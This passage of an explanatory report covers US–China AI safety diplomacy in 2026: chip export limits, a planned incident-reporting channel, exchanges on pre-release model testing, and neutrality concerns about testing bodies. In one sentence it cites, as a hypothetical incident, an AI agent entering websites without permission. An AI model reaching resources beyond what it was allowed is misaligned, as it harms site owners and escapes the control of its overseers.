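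The delay may also shrink as China makes more chips of its own. On 20 November, President Donald Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but that the Chinese would then make their own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two countries established a formal dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' statements were almost the same, except that the Americans preferred the term "super intelligence".

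On 10 November, ahead of the next summit, Bessent said that the US and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item closest to developers' daily work. Better methods could make tests cheaper, but the exchange wouldn't require anyone to run them.

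Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China promised more cooperation on AI, according to its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would cover, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

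By late November, the dialogue had produced an agreement on military decisions, a plan for an incident channel and a promise of guardrails. None of these was known to place a duty on commercial developers. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The incident channel could eventually change what developers do. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A Chinese developer required to report incidents would need staff to detect and investigate them, at least on its own servers.

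How much a developer spent would depend on how an incident was defined. Triolo's example is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online resources without permission, and a definition that covered this would require developers to watch for many small breaches. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Developers might then report only disasters that were already public.

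An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the definition was still an open question, as was who would answer at each end. Chan also thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, though he believes Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk.

### Does outside pressure look like containment?

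Chinese officials and developers can easily dismiss foreign safety demands as an attempt to hold China back, and some American proposals support that suspicion. The restriction plan calls for safety standards but is also meant to weaken the companies that would have to meet them. Bessent hopes to exchange testing methods with Beijing, but his department helped write the November chip rule, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response.

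Outside pressure could backfire if Chinese developers suspect that Washington will keep changing its demands, since they would then have little reason to pay for safety tests. Chinese researchers who call for stricter testing may also find it harder to persuade colleagues if the idea appears to come from a rival government.

The equal-testing essay replies that a safety rule good enough for American models should be good enough for Chinese ones. China already expects foreign companies to pass its checks before they offer a public chatbot there, so Beijing would struggle to object to the principle. The comparison isn't perfect, because China's checks are mostly about content.

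Europe is closer to this approach than the United States. The AI Act sets the same duties for American, Chinese and European developers, and the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to Chinese companies. Washington would have to impose binding tests on its own developers to make the same argument. In September Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

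Equal rules might still not look neutral to a Chinese developer. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls and the Entity List. A developer that gave CAISI an unreleased model would show its best work to a government that wants to hold it back. China's draft export controls might also prevent the developer from sending the model abroad.

The equal-testing essay suggests a neutral international agency, designed with China's help, whose assessments every government would accept. This would address the conflict of interest but require far more trust than the two governments have shown. Until then, foreign testers can download open-weight models and test them without permission, as CAISI and the European bodies already do. This lets them warn customers about a dangerous model, but only after its weights are public.
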